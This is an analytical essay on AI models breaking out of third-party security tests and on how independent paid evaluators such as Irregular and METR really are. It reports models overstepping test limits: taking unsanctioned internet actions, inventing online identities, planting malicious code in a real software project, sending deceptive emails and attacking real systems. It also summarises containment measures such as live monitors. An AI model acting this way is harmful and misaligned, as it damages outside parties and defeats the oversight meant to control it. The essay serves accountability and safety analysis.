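Britain's AI Security Institute also had trouble in an evaluation that began on July 25. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It listed some systems as off limits but did not say how the models could use the internet, according to OpenAI. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reports that in the same evaluation, Mythos 5 invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers.

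The institute handled the aftermath much better than Irregular did. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, three days into the evaluation, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In its report, the institute named the models and said how many incidents there were and when it detected them. It also promised an independent review. The institute says its investigation found that no harm occurred.

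Models got out of tests run by a lab, a government body and a private firm, so keeping tests inside the lab would not have solved the problem. Judging by Anthropic's records, its own testing was safer than Irregular's. Models had also exploited badly configured environments in Anthropic's tests, but none of those cases led to a break-in outside. OpenAI's experience with its own tests is evidence against the idea that a lab's own testing is safer.

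Unlike an in-house security team, an outside firm is shared by several labs. One fault at Irregular affected four competing labs, whereas four separate security teams would probably not have made the same mistake at the same time. The Next Web (2026) called this "a single point of failure" in the testing of advanced models. Sharing a supplier also helped the warning spread after Anthropic found the fault. Irregular learned of it on a Monday, and OpenAI knew about its own case by Wednesday. Without a common supplier, OpenAI would have had to read Anthropic's announcement and start its own search. Still, Irregular was running tests for all four labs and was better placed than any of them to notice the pattern earlier.

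Irregular argues that the incidents show how much the world needs rigorous testing, and Anthropic's account partly supports this. Anthropic says its own checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. Irregular's faulty tests created those conditions by accident. But Anthropic later reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone. The incidents therefore strengthen Lahav's case for realistic testing but weaken his case for trusting specialists to do it safely.

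### What labs now ask of testers

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, and it asks every organisation that tests such models with weakened safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic lists these:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each evaluation. Exceptions need Anthropic's involvement.
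- Before the real runs, the tester has the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision.
- The tester checks that the exercise has a solution, because models tend to look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

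These practices would probably have prevented most of the damage. They also mean a lab is now telling security specialists how to run a secure test, which reverses the relationship Lahav describes.

The other labs have published less detail. In August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. Adkins said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes, but did not say what they were. EconoTimes reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, but mentions no new rules for testers.

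Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. As of November 3, three months after the promise, Irregular had not announced a publication date.

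## Can a firm paid by the labs be an independent check on them?

Anthropic's new rules should make outside tests safer, but they don't make the testers more independent, because Anthropic wrote the rules and still chooses the testers. Payment alone doesn't rule out independence. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law bars those accountants from having many other ties to the company. Irregular has several such ties to the labs.

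### Supplier, evaluator or auditor?

Public debate often treats three different jobs as one. A supplier helps a lab, for example by securing its servers or training its models to resist misuse. An evaluator measures a model, as Irregular did when it counted how many challenges GPT-6 Astra could solve. An independent auditor judges whether a lab's claims are true and whether its evidence supports them. An auditor might accept all of Irregular's scores and still find that OpenAI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

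| | Supplier | Evaluator | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lab | Often the lab, sometimes donors or a government | Preferably someone other than the lab |
| Who chooses the tester? | The lab | Usually the lab | Preferably someone other than the lab |
| What access does it need? | Whatever the job requires | The model, with safeguards off if necessary | The model, internal records and staff |
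| Who controls publication? | The lab | The lab, or both by agreement | The auditor, apart from genuine secrets |
| What else can it sell the lab? | Anything | Nothing that could affect the score | Nothing |

In its July report on the incidents, Anthropic did not clearly separate these jobs. It said outside partners supply test environments and also "provide independent, third-party assessments of our models". By October it had a stricter standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

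### Irregular's other interests

Irregular is both a supplier to the labs and an evaluator. It has 50 employees and a few very large clients, so losing any one of those clients would probably hurt its business.

Irregular's work on training creates a more specific problem. If it helps make a model safer and later tests that model, it is partly assessing its own work. Even if everyone is honest, the tests can miss weaknesses, because people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

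Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new funding round. The round was not final, and Irregular did not respond to questions about it. A $1.5 billion valuation is $30 million per employee, so investors are evidently paying for expected growth, much of which depends on the labs' goodwill.

A firm that wants repeat business from labs has a reason to play down what it finds. But if it hopes to sell protection to other companies, as Irregular does, it also has a reason to make models look dangerous. The two pressures are unlikely to cancel out, and someone reading a test report can't tell which was stronger.

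None of this is evidence that Irregular has distorted a result. It did describe Astra more mildly than OpenAI did. You would expect that from a firm anxious to please its client, but also from a careful firm that had seen no attack succeed on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's record on publication is more telling. It published its own account of the Astra tests, so the labs do not keep all its work private. But it held back its account of the 2026 incidents until customers had commented, and even then the public did not learn about Google. That discretion might be reasonable for a supplier, but an auditor would have owed the public at least the number of labs affected.

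After the incidents, Nevo told Globes that no clients had left, that relationships had grown stronger, and that clients wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed. The clients' decision to stay may be sensible, since Irregular now knows more than most firms about how these tests go wrong. But it also suggests that the fear of losing clients does little to protect the outsiders whose systems the models broke into.

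### The case for staying close

A defender of Irregular could reply that independence is worth little without access. Irregular tests unreleased models with their safeguards off, and it can finish a round of testing in two or three days, soon enough to affect a release. A more distant reviewer may have only documents to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for the non-profit METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

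Labs make the same argument for bringing evaluators inside. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

This is right about access, but it doesn't show that the insider has to be a supplier. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

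METR can also work fairly quickly. It published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is fast enough to check what a lab says afterwards, but labs will still want evaluators who can report within days, in time to influence a release date.

Every outsider with deep access is another route by which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The same concern applies to Irregular, which handles unreleased models from competing labs.

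### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is now investigating the four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of Irregular's tests, under an agreement Anthropic announced on September 9. METR can examine test records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

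The terms Anthropic describes cover its own records and staff. METR would probably need Irregular's records and staff too to explain how the internet connection came to be open.

The investigation was useful before it properly began, because Anthropic's staff found the January incident while gathering records for it. But the eight weeks following the announcement ended in early November, and METR's home page still listed no report on the incidents on December 5. For now, METR's other reviews of Anthropic are better evidence of how independent METR is.

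In one of them, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

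METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research. An auditor's job is to find gaps like this in a lab's reasoning, which a score on a hacking test could not have revealed.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

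Anthropic's control over these publications has varied. It could have vetoed the October 20 review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. In November, METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove non-public information. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

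Anthropic used that power in a companion study of how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

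Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, which is much better than silence, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where experts might disagree.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises an October 13 Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised that reviewers could release their key conclusions unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5 the two companies were still pressing for tight control of reviewers' publications. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on.

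The labs were afraid that reviewers working inside them would carry secrets to competitors. Two proposals under discussion were to have lab staff watch the reviewers and to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once. If such a ban applied to whole firms, Irregular couldn't continue its business in its current form, and its staff couldn't spot problems that several labs share.

Both companies described their policies to Reuters in milder terms. OpenAI said it normally removes confidential details but does not seek to approve a report as a whole, and that reviewers may tell readers about any large cuts. Anthropic said its established evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own findings and control publication, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms until those firms know its models better.

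Anthropic's answer is hard to reconcile with the veto it held over METR's review a week later, since the two had worked together for at least a year. METR says it started the review under older terms and expects different ones in future. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the new policy did not yet apply everywhere.

A lab's power to veto publication matters even if the lab never uses it, because an evaluator who knows about the veto may soften a draft beforehand. The public also can't tell how many reports were never published.

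### Attacks over effective altruism

METR refuses the labs' money but still faces suspicion. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked some of METR's staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

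Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do. Those reasons explain the ties, but the ties could still affect an investigator's judgment.

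In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

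Size is partly a matter of money, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it delay a model or keep giving METR access after a critical report. METR also relies on labs for model access and for the tokens it uses in its tests.

Irregular's critics make similar accusations. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), a hostile article, calls Irregular an "Israeli Effective Altruist firm". It alleges that Omer Nevo sits on the boards of Effective Altruism Israel and two related charities, and that Irregular's first investor was Good Ventures, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of the movement. It also identifies Sella Nevo, Lahav's co-speaker in Paris, as Omer Nevo's brother.

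If Effort has these facts right, Irregular should disclose them alongside its work, though they would not show that it misreported a test. Shared worries about AI would be more likely to make the firm exaggerate a model's dangers than go easy on a lab, so its commercial ties are the better reason to doubt its independence from its clients.

Effort is less reliable about the incidents themselves. It claims that Claude's hacking of real systems fell to zero once Anthropic's staff told the models not to do it, and that Anthropic and Irregular are therefore fully responsible. That result comes from one condition of Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5, and the model kept attacking when there was weaker evidence that the target was real. Effort is right, though, that none of the prompts told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

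### What would make testers more independent?

The obvious remedy is to change who pays, but Anthropic has found this difficult. In September it named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the headline of an earlier Next Web story that Stan links to, Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that "this is not how it should work". Accenture could lose Anthropic's fees without much harm, but Irregular is far smaller. To meet Anthropic's October standard, Irregular would probably need much more income from other sources, or someone other than the labs to pay for its tests.

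Publishing more evidence would help no matter who pays the evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view. This would also make it much harder for labs to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra helped write METR's Hugging Face report and admits that it fell short of this ideal, because METR explained its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

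For Irregular, this would mean publishing its test settings, the number of runs and a good sample of what the models did. It could not publish everything, since future models might learn the answers to its challenges and attackers might use the unpatched flaws. But the critics of its August account mostly wanted dates, totals and some way to check the repairs, none of which would help an attacker.

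Cotra also doubts that auditing in the strict sense is possible yet, because labs' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Even an independent evaluator can use a bad test. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's science and independence. Hacking tests are sounder than most, because evaluators can check whether the model retrieved the hidden text.

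So far the labs have mostly made voluntary promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The White House prefers the industry to police itself. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that voluntary measures depend only on the companies' goodwill, "and I don't think that's sufficient".

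A law could make outside review compulsory. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by comparing AI labs with aircraft makers and drug companies, which do not have the final say on whether their own products are safe.

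The effect on Irregular would depend on the conditions of the licence. If a licence only required technical skill, Irregular could probably qualify and carry on much as before, with a licence that made it look more independent than it is. If licensed firms could not sell other services to the labs they judged, Irregular would have to choose between auditing and its training and protection work.

It might suit everyone if someone other than Irregular served as the independent check. A licensed auditor with access to a lab's records would still need people who can build a realistic company network and measure how well a model attacks it. The auditor could hire Irregular for that, choose the tests and own the results. Irregular would be doing the same work it does now, but for a client with no model to release.
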